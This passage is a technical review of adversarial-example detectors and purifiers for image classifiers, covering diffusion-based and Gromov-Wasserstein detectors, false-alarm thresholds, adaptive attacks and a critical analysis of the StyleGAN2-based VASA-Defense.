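Lorenz and colleagues built a detector from a diffusion model and found that it did better at 512 pixels than at 224. The model turns an image into noise without adding any randomness, then turns the noise back into an image. This reconstruction differs slightly from the original, and the differences follow a different pattern if the original was adversarial. A ResNet trained on the reconstructions learns to recognise that pattern.

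They tested both sizes with PGD at 1/255, aimed at the classifier by an attacker who ignored the detector.

| Image side | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 93.2% | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| 512 pixels | 98.0% | 98.5% | 2.6% |

With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked test images at each size, the difference is too large to be sampling error. But image size may not be the whole cause, because a different pretrained diffusion model was used at each size. The comparison also covers only one attack at one perturbation budget. At 224 pixels, accuracy was already 99.1% against PGD at 4/255, so it had little room to rise with stronger perturbations.

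Attacks could be easier to detect in larger images. When a detector looks for a known pattern in random noise, its chance of finding the pattern increases with the pattern's L2 norm. At a fixed L-infinity budget, that norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a 512×512 image contains about 2.3 times as strong a signal as a 224×224 one. An attacker who uses only as much perturbation as necessary may remove this advantage. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments, the L2 norm needed to fool the classifier rose with image size for food photographs but often fell for AI-generated images.

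The diffusion detector is also slow. Lorenz and colleagues used 1,000 steps to recover each image, and accuracy at 224 pixels dropped to 80.3% with 500 steps and 53.0% with 250. Running 1,000 steps would take about 40 seconds at the 40 milliseconds per step measured for DiffPure, not counting the time to turn the image into noise. Lorenz and colleagues also report that the detector catches very few attacks that were absent from the training data.

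*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares two representations of the same image. One is the classifier's embedding, the list of activations just before its final layer. The other comes from multiplying each pixel value by a power of 10 and rounding the result to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each value determines whether to round up or down. With a multiplier of 100, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

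An attack usually moves an image close to the wrong class in the embedding, but its neighbours in the prime-rounded version change much less. The detector measures the mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which can compare two sets of points that lie in different spaces. It looks for the matching γ that best preserves the distances within each set:

GW² = min over γ of Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|² γ(x, y) γ(x′, y′).

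Here x and x′ are neighbours in the embedding, and y and y′ are neighbours in the prime-rounded space. The detector calculates this for nearby images and for the centres of larger clusters, compares the neighbours' labels, and passes the resulting six numbers to a trained model.

The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with that of two older detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class. All the attacks target a ResNet-18 without taking the detectors into account. The patch attack overwrites a small square of the image. AdvAD, PGN and BSR are newer attacks.

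| Attack | Gromov-Wasserstein, CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.8% → 95.6% | 91.7% → 50.0% | 74.4% → 68.9% |
| Square Attack | 97.6% → 96.7% | 89.1% → 50.0% | 88.5% → 84.2% |
| Patch | 98.0% → 96.2% | 86.4% → 50.0% | 67.3% → 73.7% |
| AdvAD | 96.4% → 97.6% | 54.4% → 50.0% | 41.3% → 55.9% |
| PGN | 96.5% → 96.3% | 70.8% → 50.0% | 61.0% → 63.2% |
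| BSR | 95.0% → 97.8% | 73.0% → 50.0% | 42.4% → 59.4% |

A developer can't predict how well a detector will work on ImageNet from its CIFAR-10 score, because the change of dataset affects detectors differently. The Gromov-Wasserstein detector averaged about 97% on both datasets. Feature squeezing did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for four of the six attacks. The Mahalanobis detector flagged every ImageNet image, clean or attacked, which gives 50% accuracy when half the images are adversarial.

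Kaul and colleagues also argue that separation between clean and attacked images should grow with input dimension. Their lower bound on the gap has the form

gap ≥ c₁nσ²ε² − c₂R²,

where σ reflects how strongly the embedding responds to small changes, R is the radius of a clean image's neighbourhood in the prime-rounded space, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term grows with n. However, their bound on R allows it to grow with √n, in which case the subtracted term grows just as fast. The theorem guarantees a gap only when the first term is much larger, and the experiments show no consistent gain from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

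### Setting the threshold

Detection is much harder in use than in most tests, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images a day and 100 of them are adversarial. At the ImageNet rates in the review, LID would catch 82 attacks and raise about 14,500 false alarms. NSS would catch 84 and raise about 6,200. At ten seconds per image, checking the flagged images would take 40 hours of work a day with LID and 17 with NSS.

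The share of alarms that are real attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of images that are adversarial, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. For LID this is 0.6%, and for NSS it is 1.3%. Kaul and colleagues report that 98% of the images their detector flagged in the ImageNet test with Square Attack were adversarial. Half the test images were attacks, so this implies a false-positive rate of about 2%. With one attack per 1,000 images, only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

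A threshold is more useful when it is based on the number of false alarms the operator can handle. A team that processes 100,000 images a day and can check 100 false alarms needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The developer scores a large set of clean images, sets the threshold so that one in 1,000 exceeds it, and then measures how many attacks the detector catches.

Published detection rates are a poor guide to performance at such a strict threshold. Aldahdooh and colleagues used false-positive rates of 5% to 10% for most unsupervised detectors, and Kaul and colleagues set the older detectors to 15% or 20%. The last column below gives estimates for 0.1%, assuming that clean and attacked images have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. Real scores may have longer tails, which would make the results worse.

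| Detector | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms | Images flagged per attack caught | Estimated attacks caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, ImageNet | 82 | 14,500 | 178 | 13 |
| NSS, ImageNet | 84 | 6,200 | 75 | 29 |
| Diffusion detector, 224 pixels | 95 | 8,700 | 92 | 47 |
| Diffusion detector, 512 pixels | 98.5 | 2,600 | 27 | 85 |

Accuracy is only five points higher at 512 pixels than at 224, but at the stricter threshold the estimated number of attacks caught nearly doubles.

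Checking a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% takes many clean images. At that rate, a test with 1,000 of them, as in Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, would produce one false alarm on average, far too few to measure the rate. A test with 100,000 would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

The clean images should also match the size, compression and resizing of the images the system will receive. For example, if the average error per value stays the same, a reconstruction error summed over all pixel values is about 49 times larger for a 224×224 image than for a 32×32 one, so a threshold set on the smaller images would flag almost all the larger ones.

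False alarms are less of a problem if flagged images go to a purifier instead of a person. At 1.08 seconds per image, NADD would take 30 GPU-hours to purify all 100,000 images but only about two to purify those NSS flags. The other clean images would reach the classifier unchanged, but any attack the detector misses would also bypass the purifier.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the ImageNet detection rates above assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, including Metzen and colleagues' network, and bypassed every one. Six did much worse than claimed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

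One of their attacks merges the classifier and detector into a single function. It keeps the classifier's scores Zⱼ and adds an extra class with the score

(D(x) + 1) · max Zⱼ(x),

where D is positive if the detector flags the image. The extra class then scores highest exactly when the detector raises an alarm, provided that the classifier's top score is positive. An ordinary attack that pushes the image into any other wrong class fools both networks at once. On MNIST this succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

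Some apparent signs of an attack also turned out to be specific to MNIST. One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much each pattern varies across the dataset. Adversarial digits varied unusually strongly in the last patterns, but Aldahdooh and colleagues list the method as ineffective on CIFAR-10. This is probably partly because small changes stand out more against a digit's plain background than in a photograph, which has texture almost everywhere.

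An attacker may not need any details of the detector to evade it. The review describes how later researchers broke LID with high-confidence adversarial examples that they created without using the detector.

Kaul and colleagues tested attackers who knew their detector's design but not its secret bits. These attackers tried to fool the classifier while keeping both representations close to those of the original image, averaged over many guesses at the bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of 28-pixel greyscale images. These results are stronger evidence than the ImageNet scores, but they come from much smaller images. The attack also didn't directly target the detector's final score, and Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with an obvious but poorly chosen objective can make a detector look much more robust than it is.

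There is also a theoretical reason to question very high scores. Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works against every perturbation of size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

Suppose the system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. An attacker submits x′, which is within ε/2 of x. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search must succeed because x itself is in range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x, so its label must be correct.

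The search would take far too long to run on real images, but the argument is still useful for checking claims about a detector. Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of clean ImageNet photographs, its detector wrongly flags 2% of them, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can find an undetected adversarial example for only 5%. Even if these three failures affect entirely different photographs, 69% remain safe. The reduction then gives a classifier with at least 69% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best adversarially trained ImageNet model that Lorenz and colleagues list reaches 59.6%.

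Such a detector would therefore also imply a large advance in robust classification. That is possible, but the test more likely missed some successful attacks. The argument doesn't apply to a score measured only against attackers who ignore the detector, because that score isn't a claim about every perturbation.

A detector could also offer protection if the adversarial examples that evade it are too hard to find. Secret bits may provide this kind of protection, but only while they stay secret. Both of Kaul and colleagues' adaptive attacks assume that the attacker hasn't learned them.

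## Detecting attacks by changing an image's style

A face-identification system should still return the same name if the person in a photograph smiles a little more. The wrong name produced by an attack is usually less stable, because the attacker computed the perturbation for one exact set of pixel values. Wang and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, VASA-Defense. It makes many copies of the input with small style changes, such as a wider smile, and flags the input if too few copies keep its label. Wang and colleagues released a first version in 2020 and published a revised one in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2022. The results below come from the revision.

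A style transformation changes features that shouldn't affect the label, so the choice of features depends on the task. For example, changing a person's smile is suitable when the classifier identifies people, but not when it detects smiles. Wang and colleagues also varied the thickness of handwritten digits, the colour of cats' fur and the style of cars' headlights.

They compare labels because they doubt that reconstruction error, which MagNet's detector uses, works on large photographs. Noise and complicated texture are hard to reconstruct even in an unattacked image, and a small perturbation adds little to the error.

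### How StyleGAN2 represents an image

The copies come from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network that Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, trained on the FFHQ portraits and other collections. StyleGAN2 converts its latent code, a random list of 512 numbers called z, into a second list of 512 numbers, w, and uses w at every layer, whereas an ordinary generator receives its latent code only at the first layer. At each layer, a learned function turns w into a set of scaling factors, called a style, which strengthen some of the layer's features and weaken others.

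The generator starts from a 4-by-4 grid and repeatedly doubles the side length until it reaches 1,024 pixels. On faces, the layers working at 4 and 8 pixels mostly control pose and face shape. Those at 16 and 32 pixels control the eyes, nose, mouth and expression, and the later ones add colour and fine detail. Features of the picture are much less entangled in w than in z, so it is easier to change one without changing the others.

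Most layers also receive a noise map, a grid of random numbers that supplies details such as the exact position of each hair. A 1,024-pixel generator has 17 of these maps.

To edit an existing photograph, a developer has to find a code, w, and noise maps that reproduce it. Karras and colleagues could do this almost perfectly for images that StyleGAN2 had generated, but their reconstructions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals. Choosing a separate w for each layer gives a closer match, but it also lets the generator reproduce pictures that it would never normally produce. This is a drawback when the aim is to make an image more like ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues describe w as a single list of 512 numbers.

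### From a photograph to a set of edited copies

VASA, the image model in VASA-Defense, adds an encoder to StyleGAN2. The encoder records the average and the spread of the features at each of its layers and combines them into a first estimate of w. A discriminator network is trained to distinguish real photographs paired with the encoder's codes from generated images paired with the codes that produced them. The encoder can make these pairs indistinguishable only by learning codes that fit their images. Wang and colleagues trained one VASA model on 20,000 clean images from each dataset.

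One pass through the encoder isn't accurate enough for an unfamiliar photograph, so the system refines the code and noise maps together for 700 steps of gradient descent. Each step reduces the loss

L = λ₁ · LPIPS(G(w, b), x) + λ₂ · ‖G(w, b) − x‖² + α · R(b),

where x is the input, b is the set of noise maps and G(w, b) is the regenerated image. The first two terms measure perceptual and pixel differences from the input. R is a penalty that keeps neighbouring values in the noise maps uncorrelated, so that the maps don't become a second copy of the picture. During the first half of the steps, the system adds random noise to w, which helps the search to avoid poor matches.

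The developer finds the style axis once, in advance. For a smile, this requires a collection of faces scored by how much each person is smiling. Wang and colleagues suggest getting the scores from a commercial face-recognition service. The developer encodes the faces, splits them at the median score and fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups' codes apart. The regression finds a flat boundary between the groups, and the direction perpendicular to it, a, is the smile axis.

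The system then shifts the refined code along the axis by different amounts and generates an image from each:

ŵᵢ = w* + γᵢ · a.

Here w* is the refined code and γᵢ sets how far and in which direction copy i moves. By default γ stays within 25% of the spread of that style in the labelled images, so most copies look very much like the original.

### The consistency value

The classifier labels the input and each of its V edited copies. The consistency value is the share of copies that receive the same label as the input:

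consistency = (number of copies with C(copy) = C(x)) / V,

where C is the classifier.

In an invented example with 200 copies of each image, the smile varies widely enough in the labelled faces that the default limit lets γ run from −1 to 1, so the copies are about 0.01 apart. An ordinary photograph of person 12 gets the label 12, as do 194 of its copies, so its consistency value is 194/200 = 0.97. An attacker alters another photograph of person 12 so that the classifier labels it 40. Of its copies, 16 get the label 40, 170 get the correct label 12 and 14 get other labels, so its consistency value is 16/200 = 0.08. The 170 correctly labelled copies lower the value just as the other 14 do, because neither group has the same label as the input.

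The developer sets the threshold using only clean images. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the developer computes the consistency values of 2,000 clean photographs and chooses a threshold that 14 of them fall below. If that threshold is 0.62, the system accepts the first photograph and flags the second. It would also accept an attacked photograph with 150 matching copies, because its consistency value, 0.75, is above the threshold.

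Wang and colleagues allow a different classifier from the one under attack to compute the consistency value, but this could let attacks go undetected. If the attack doesn't fool the second classifier, that classifier will label the input and all its copies correctly, and the image will pass with a perfect score even though the first classifier still gets it wrong.

### Results on digits, cats, cars and faces

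Wang and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST digits, 256-pixel cats and 512-pixel cars from the LSUN dataset, and 1,024-pixel FFHQ portraits. For each dataset they used 5,000 clean images and 5,000 successful adversarial examples, plus another 2,000 clean images to set thresholds. They generated 1,000 edited copies of each image along a single style axis. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector.

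On faces, the detector caught 92% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and accepted 99.3% of clean images. It therefore missed about 400 of the 5,000 attacks and wrongly flagged about 35 of the 5,000 clean portraits. The paper gives the rejection rate for clean images as 0.07%, but its other figures imply 0.7%. If 100 of every 100,000 images were attacks, only about one alarm in nine would be real at 0.7%, compared with more than half at 0.07%.

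The detection rate on faces was above 90% for every attack in the main test. On MNIST it was near 100%. For example, the detector caught 99.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks while accepting 99.9% of clean digits. Wang and colleagues describe the results on cats and cars as comparable to those on faces.

They also report catching about 90% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on faces at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Their test sets are too small to establish a rate that low, since 0.01% of 5,000 images is half an image. Even with no false positives in 5,000 images, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%.

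Wang and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy on clean faces was 90.92% in a separate comparison with adversarial training. If this is the share of clean faces accepted, the false-positive rate was about 9%, not 0.7%. It might instead be the share of faces that the whole system accepted and identified correctly, but that should be about 94%, since the classifier is 94.7% accurate and the detector accepts 99.3% of clean images. They don't explain the difference. Anyone relying on the detector would need to measure its false-positive rate again.

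Wang and colleagues also call the face task identity recognition without explaining where the identity labels for the FFHQ portraits came from, so its difficulty is unclear. Adding a small smile is less likely to change the predicted identity when a classifier distinguishes between two dissimilar people than when it distinguishes between thousands, some of whom look alike. A classifier with many identities could therefore produce lower consistency values on clean photographs and more false alarms.

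### Comparing it with other defences

Wang and colleagues compared VASA-Defense with MagNet, Defense-GAN and FBGAN, another purifier that regenerates images with a GAN. Each cell gives the percentage on MNIST, then on faces.

| Defence | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASA-Defense | 99.9 → 92.9 | 99.6 → 93.8 | 100 → 99.9 |
| MagNet | 19.6 → 40.5 | 49.4 → 53.4 | 74.6 → 59.2 |
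| Defense-GAN | 80.1 → 28.2 | 81.1 → 30.1 | 83.2 → 32.1 |
| FBGAN | 90.8 → 35.5 | not reported | 80.4 → 33.7 |
| None | 0 → 0 | 19.1 → 2.1 | 91.2 → 25.6 |

Defense-GAN and FBGAN score more than 45 points lower on faces than on digits, while VASA-Defense scores at most seven points lower. The scores for the different defences probably don't measure the same thing, so the smaller drop may not be strong evidence that VASA-Defense works better on large images.

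VASA-Defense's score of 99.9% on faces attacked with FGSM almost certainly counts flagged images as successes, because the classifier labels only 94.7% of unattacked faces correctly. Wang and colleagues label all the figures "classifier accuracy", but Defense-GAN and FBGAN don't flag images, so they succeed only if the classifier labels the purified image correctly, which is harder.

A fairer test would also use Defense-GAN as a detector, flagging any image whose label changes after purification. Its score could rise sharply, because it would detect an attack even when its blurry reconstruction of the face received the wrong identity, as long as that identity differed from the one the attack had produced. But the blurring would also cause many false alarms on clean faces, and the comparison includes no false-positive rates.

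The attacks also differ between the two datasets. Wang and colleagues' default FGSM budget is 0.005 for MNIST and 0.05 for faces, or about 1 and 13 brightness steps. This tenfold increase could explain much of the drop under FGSM, including the undefended classifier's fall from 91.2% to 25.6%.

The rival defences may also have been poorly tuned. All three score below the undefended classifier on MNIST under FGSM. Samangouei and colleagues reported 93.3% for Defense-GAN under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, which is 60 times the default in these tests, although the attacker in their test used a substitute classifier. MagNet also does better on faces than on digits under two of the three attacks, which doesn't fit with performance simply declining as images get larger.

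VASA-Defense also did better than two other detectors that check several versions of an image, including one that rotates it. On faces, it beat adversarial training by 90.16% to 11.87%. But the adversarial training used only single-step FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps. Training on PGD attacks with a smaller budget would have been a much stronger baseline.

### Does changing the style matter?

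An edited copy has a different smile from the input, but the generator has also redrawn the whole image. Redrawing alone may be enough to remove the attacker's label. Setting every γ to zero would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

Their other results suggest that redrawing the image accounts for much of the detection. When they limited the shift to 10% of the style's spread instead of 25%, the detector still caught more than 85% of attacks, even though copies with such small shifts are close to plain reconstructions. In one demonstration, every edited copy of a face attacked with the basic iterative method was classified as the correct identity, as would happen if the generator had left out the perturbation.

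Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) provide independent evidence in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*. They attacked a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling, then regenerated the attacked images with StyleGAN2. Regeneration alone recovered much of the accuracy lost to the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They then made copies of each image by replacing the part of its StyleGAN2 code that controls fine detail with the same part from a random face, which mainly changes the colours. Averaging the classifier's predictions over these copies improved accuracy further under FGSM and PGD, but they report no such gain under Carlini-Wagner.

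This experiment tests VASA-Defense only indirectly, because Chai and colleagues tried to recover the correct label rather than detect the attack, used a different edit, and had a classifier with only two classes. Still, it shows that changing the style after regeneration can further improve label recovery for some attacks, although most of the improvement comes from regeneration.

Shifting the code also gives the detector a graded score, so the developer can adjust the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold. With 200 shifted copies, the score can take 201 values. A single plain reconstruction doesn't allow this adjustment because the label either changes or stays the same.

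The shifts might also cause some of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues report that nearly all the clean images their detector wrongly flagged got the correct label after regeneration. The plain reconstructions may have kept the correct label while the shifted copies lost it, in which case a detector without shifts would have accepted those images. Alternatively, the classifier may have mislabelled the original photographs and labelled the copies correctly.

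Wang and colleagues present this recovery as a way to reduce false positives. In use, though, the system can't distinguish clean flagged images from attacked ones, so it would have to regenerate and accept both. Only some of the attacked images returned to the correct label. Used this way, the system is a purifier, and the share of flagged attacks that still receive a wrong label would matter more than the detection rate.

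### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Because the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks minimise the perturbation, they tend to leave the image just across the classifier's decision boundary, where almost any small change can push it back. Regenerating a face and altering its smile changes the image much more than the attack does, so tests on these attacks may overstate how well the detector works.

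An attacker can avoid the problem by requiring a larger margin, but Wang and colleagues don't state what margin they used for the Carlini-Wagner attack. If it was zero, the 92% detection rate is weak evidence that the method would detect attacks that go further past the boundary.

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it is a better test of whether the detector depends on attacks stopping at the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using FGSM examples and then tested the detector on PGD as an unfamiliar attack. Detection fell from about 90% to almost 85% on faces and from 99% to 95% on MNIST. These modest falls suggest that the detector doesn't depend entirely on attacks stopping there. A better check would raise the Carlini-Wagner margin in steps and measure the detection rate at each one.

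### Was this a test at 1,024 pixels?

Wang and colleagues classified faces with a version of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, which they retrained on the portraits. VGG-16 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The appendix describes the classifier's layers and filters but not its input size, and the timing experiment uses faces at 224 pixels. The classifier may therefore have received portraits shrunk to about one pixel for every 21 in the original.

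If the attacks were computed on the shrunken portraits, the attacker controlled only 150,528 values instead of 3,145,728. The results would then show that a detector can work with a 1,024-pixel generator, but not that it withstands attacks on 1,024-pixel images. VGG-16 can be adapted to larger inputs, so it remains uncertain whether the attacks were computed on the shrunken portraits.

Image size also changes what the attack budgets mean. One of the iterative attacks had an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread over a 1,024-pixel portrait, that is an RMS change of 0.07 brightness steps, far too small to store reliably in an ordinary 8-bit file. At 224 pixels, it is about a third of a step. Regeneration should easily remove a perturbation this faint at either size, which may be why all the copies in the demonstration returned to the correct identity.

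### Why a short code helps with large images

The code w has 512 numbers whether the generator produces 256-pixel or 1,024-pixel faces. The style axis therefore also has 512 numbers at every image size, and shifting a code takes almost no computation. A code this short can record little of a perturbation spread over three million pixel values.

The noise maps weaken this argument. At 1,024 pixels the 17 maps contain about 2.8 million numbers, nearly as many as the image itself, and the system adjusts all of them to match the input. Karras and colleagues found that without a penalty on the maps, the search stored parts of the picture in them. They gave the penalty a weight of 100,000 and the image term a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues list a weight of 100,000 for the penalty and for both image terms, so their penalty is far weaker relative to the image terms than that of Karras and colleagues.

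This could be a misprint. If it isn't, the noise maps may have kept fine detail from the input, including some of the perturbation. They evidently didn't keep enough to preserve most of the attackers' labels, at least when the attackers ignored the detector. An attacker who knew about the maps could look for perturbations that they reproduce well. Because the penalty discourages only correlations between neighbouring values, a perturbation that resembles random noise might avoid it.

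### Training and running costs

Wang and colleagues trained VASA on eight V100s, an older data-centre GPU.

| Image side (pixels) | Training time | GPU-days | Pixels relative to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 days | 24 | 1 |
| 512 | 4 days | 32 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 6 days | 48 | 16 |

Training time only doubles while the number of pixels grows 16-fold. These times may not include all the training required, because Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained StyleGAN2. Karras and colleagues needed nine days to train StyleGAN2 on the FFHQ portraits, also on eight V100s. A developer with a new kind of image and no suitable generator might have to do both training runs.

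Wang and colleagues report that the detector takes 0.12 seconds per face on a laptop, which covers generating 200 edited copies of a 224-pixel face. That many copies were enough to catch at least 90% of attacks on average. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, generating the copies at 1,024 pixels would take about 2.5 seconds.

The 0.12 seconds doesn't appear to include labelling the copies. Wang and colleagues report that classifying one face takes 0.026 seconds, so labelling 200 copies one at a time would take 5.2 seconds, although processing them in batches would be faster.

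More importantly, the figure excludes the 700 refinement steps. Chai and colleagues measured 30 to 45 seconds for 500 steps of a similar search on a V100, depending on the image size. At that rate, 700 steps would take 42 to 63 seconds, at least 350 times as long as generating the copies, though this is a rough estimate because the two searches use different optimisers. Wang and colleagues also report "around two minutes" for computing the latent representation on a desktop PC, which would be plausible for a single image.

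Checking 100,000 images a day would therefore take roughly 49 to 73 V100s for the refinement alone. NADD would need two H100s to purify the same number of 256-pixel images, though an H100 is a much faster GPU. Developers could reduce the number of steps, but the copies would match their inputs less closely. When *Enjoy Your Editing* (2021) fitted codes to 20 real faces with a different method, the average squared error after 500 steps was nearly double the error after 4,000. VASA's encoder gives the search a better starting point, so using fewer steps may reduce its accuracy less.

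### One generator for each kind of image

The method can't simply be applied to general photographs. A VASA model trained on faces works only on faces, and general photographs are much harder to regenerate. Chai and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell substantially when they regenerated the photographs, and that regenerated CIFAR-10 images were also harder to classify than the originals. If regeneration changed a clean image's label, the detector would raise a false alarm.

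Even within one kind of image, the generator may lose details that a task needs. StyleGAN2 couldn't reproduce the make and model of a car, so Chai and colleagues replaced the 196 classes in their car dataset with three broad body types. They also report trouble with fine textures, ornate backgrounds and unusual poses. A similar loss of detail could affect a face-identification system that has to distinguish many similar-looking people.

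Some style changes affect identity. Chai and colleagues avoided changing the middle layers of StyleGAN2 because this could turn the subject into a different one. Changes to the earliest layers didn't always preserve a face's identity either. Expression depends mainly on the middle layers. A small shift along a learned smile axis is gentler than the random replacements Chai and colleagues used, but a developer should still check that it preserves identity for every group of people the system serves.

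Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that a generator can reproduce images unlike those in its training data, but that small shifts in the resulting codes badly distort the picture. A clean photograph taken from an odd angle or with a hand across the face might therefore receive a low consistency value, so the threshold needs to be set on clean images that include such cases.

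### Attackers who know about the detector

Wang and colleagues tested attackers with full knowledge of the classifier and detector, and trained a stronger version of the detector to resist them. Instead of counting matching copies, it takes the whole consistency vector, a list with a 1 for each copy that keeps the input's label and a 0 for each that doesn't. A small neural network for each class then decides whether the list looks normal. For class k, training minimises

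E[max over δ of L(hₖ(v(x + δ)), 0)] + E[L(hₖ(v(x)), 1)],

where hₖ is the network, v is the consistency vector and L is the classification loss. The first average covers images from other classes, each with the perturbation δ that best fools the network. The second covers clean images from class k.

The attacker alternates between two goals, changing the image until it fools the classifier and then trying to fool the detector. On MNIST, the detector was more than 98% accurate with under 10% false positives. On faces, overall accuracy was above 80% with under 20% false positives, compared with 0.7% in the main test.

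Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that averages its gradients over the defence's randomness. It succeeded on under 20% of faces, compared with about 99% for an undefended classifier at the same budget. They argue that the defence breaks the link between the pixels and the gradient by adding random noise inside the generator and editing the image in latent space.

This argument is weak because the defence itself uses gradients through the generator to adjust the code and the noise maps in each of its 700 refinement steps. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute these gradients too. The randomness is also limited, since all the copies lie along one style axis within a known range, so an attacker can average over a sample of shifts. Wang and colleagues found that more copies made adaptive attacks easier to detect and attributed this to added uncertainty, but extra copies also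 give a more precise estimate of the same average.

The consistency vector hinders the attack more than the latent space does. Its entries are all 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the vector unchanged and gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues don't describe a smooth substitute. Without one, their attacks may have failed because they had no useful gradient, which is a known way for defences to look stronger than they are. The same problem would affect the adversarial examples used to train the stronger detector.

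An attacker could avoid the 0s and 1s by raising the wrong label's average score across the edited copies, since those scores change smoothly with the copies. The attacker would still have to work out how a change to the input affects the refined code after 700 steps. Wang and colleagues report that their adaptive attack used four times the usual memory. Storing every step for an exact gradient would normally take hundreds of times the usual memory, so the attack probably approximated the refinement or left it out. An attacker could try better approximations, such as computing gradients through the encoder alone and then checking each result against the full system.

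The stronger detector's training method also has a mixed record. It comes from *GAT* (2019), where the networks examine images directly instead of consistency vectors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says its researchers "initially believed" the original method would resist their attacks, which implies that they later changed their minds. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a similar failure for a detector based on the classifier's scores. The researchers repeatedly attacked it and retrained it on the new adversarial examples, but they could always find more that evaded it.

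Neither study tested VASA-Defense, and no independent replication or attack appears to have been published. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might defeat it. They suggest training many VASA models and choosing one at random for each image, so that an attacker wouldn't know which to target. At 1,024 pixels, each extra model would take 48 GPU-days to train. Models trained on the same faces might also share weaknesses, so a perturbation designed to fool several of them could work on the rest.

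## Purifying by changing style or appearance

VASA-Defense uses regenerated copies of a photograph to decide whether to flag it. A purifier can use the same kind of generator but return the classifier's label for the regenerated image. Some methods change the input this way at inference, while others vary the appearance of the training images so that the classifier learns to depend less on appearance.

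### Regenerating a face with StyleGAN2

Before StyleGAN2 can regenerate a face, the system has to find the face's latent code, which is called inversion. Nie and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with DiffPure on CelebA-HQ faces:

- Optimisation takes 500 steps to reduce the perceptual difference between the generated face and the input.
- An encoder predicts the code in one pass.
- The combined method starts from an encoder's code and refines it for 500 steps.

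All three use a separate w for each layer of the generator. The comparison also includes NVAE, an autoencoder that describes an image with many latent codes, from coarse to fine. One classifier detects eyeglasses and the other detects smiles. The attacker used BPDA+EOT with an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

| Purifier | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, robust | Smiling, clean | Smiling, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
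| NVAE | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| StyleGAN2, optimisation | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimisation | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

The purifiers with the highest clean accuracy did worst under attack, probably because they also reproduced more of the perturbation. On eyeglasses, the combined method's clean accuracy was 5.4 points higher than that of the encoder alone, but its robust accuracy was 49 points lower. On smiles, almost no attacked faces were still classified correctly.

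The same problem may affect VASA-Defense, which also refines an encoder's code. It appears to use a single w, which leaves less room to encode the perturbation, but its noise maps add room. VASA-Defense can also flag an image as adversarial without recovering the right label.

The encoder's 75% may be too high. BPDA usually computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, which is a poor approximation when the purifier redraws the input instead of copying it closely. The encoder and DiffPure may therefore owe some of their advantage to a weaker attack. An attacker could compute exact gradients through the encoder and generator, since both are ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy about 11 points further than BPDA+EOT did.

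With only two classes, guessing also scores well. If about half the faces are smiling, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so DiffPure's 59.1% is slightly better than chance and the encoder's 40.4% is worse. The eyeglasses figures depend on how many people in the test set wear glasses. If one in 20 does, always answering "no glasses" is 95% accurate, with or without an attack.

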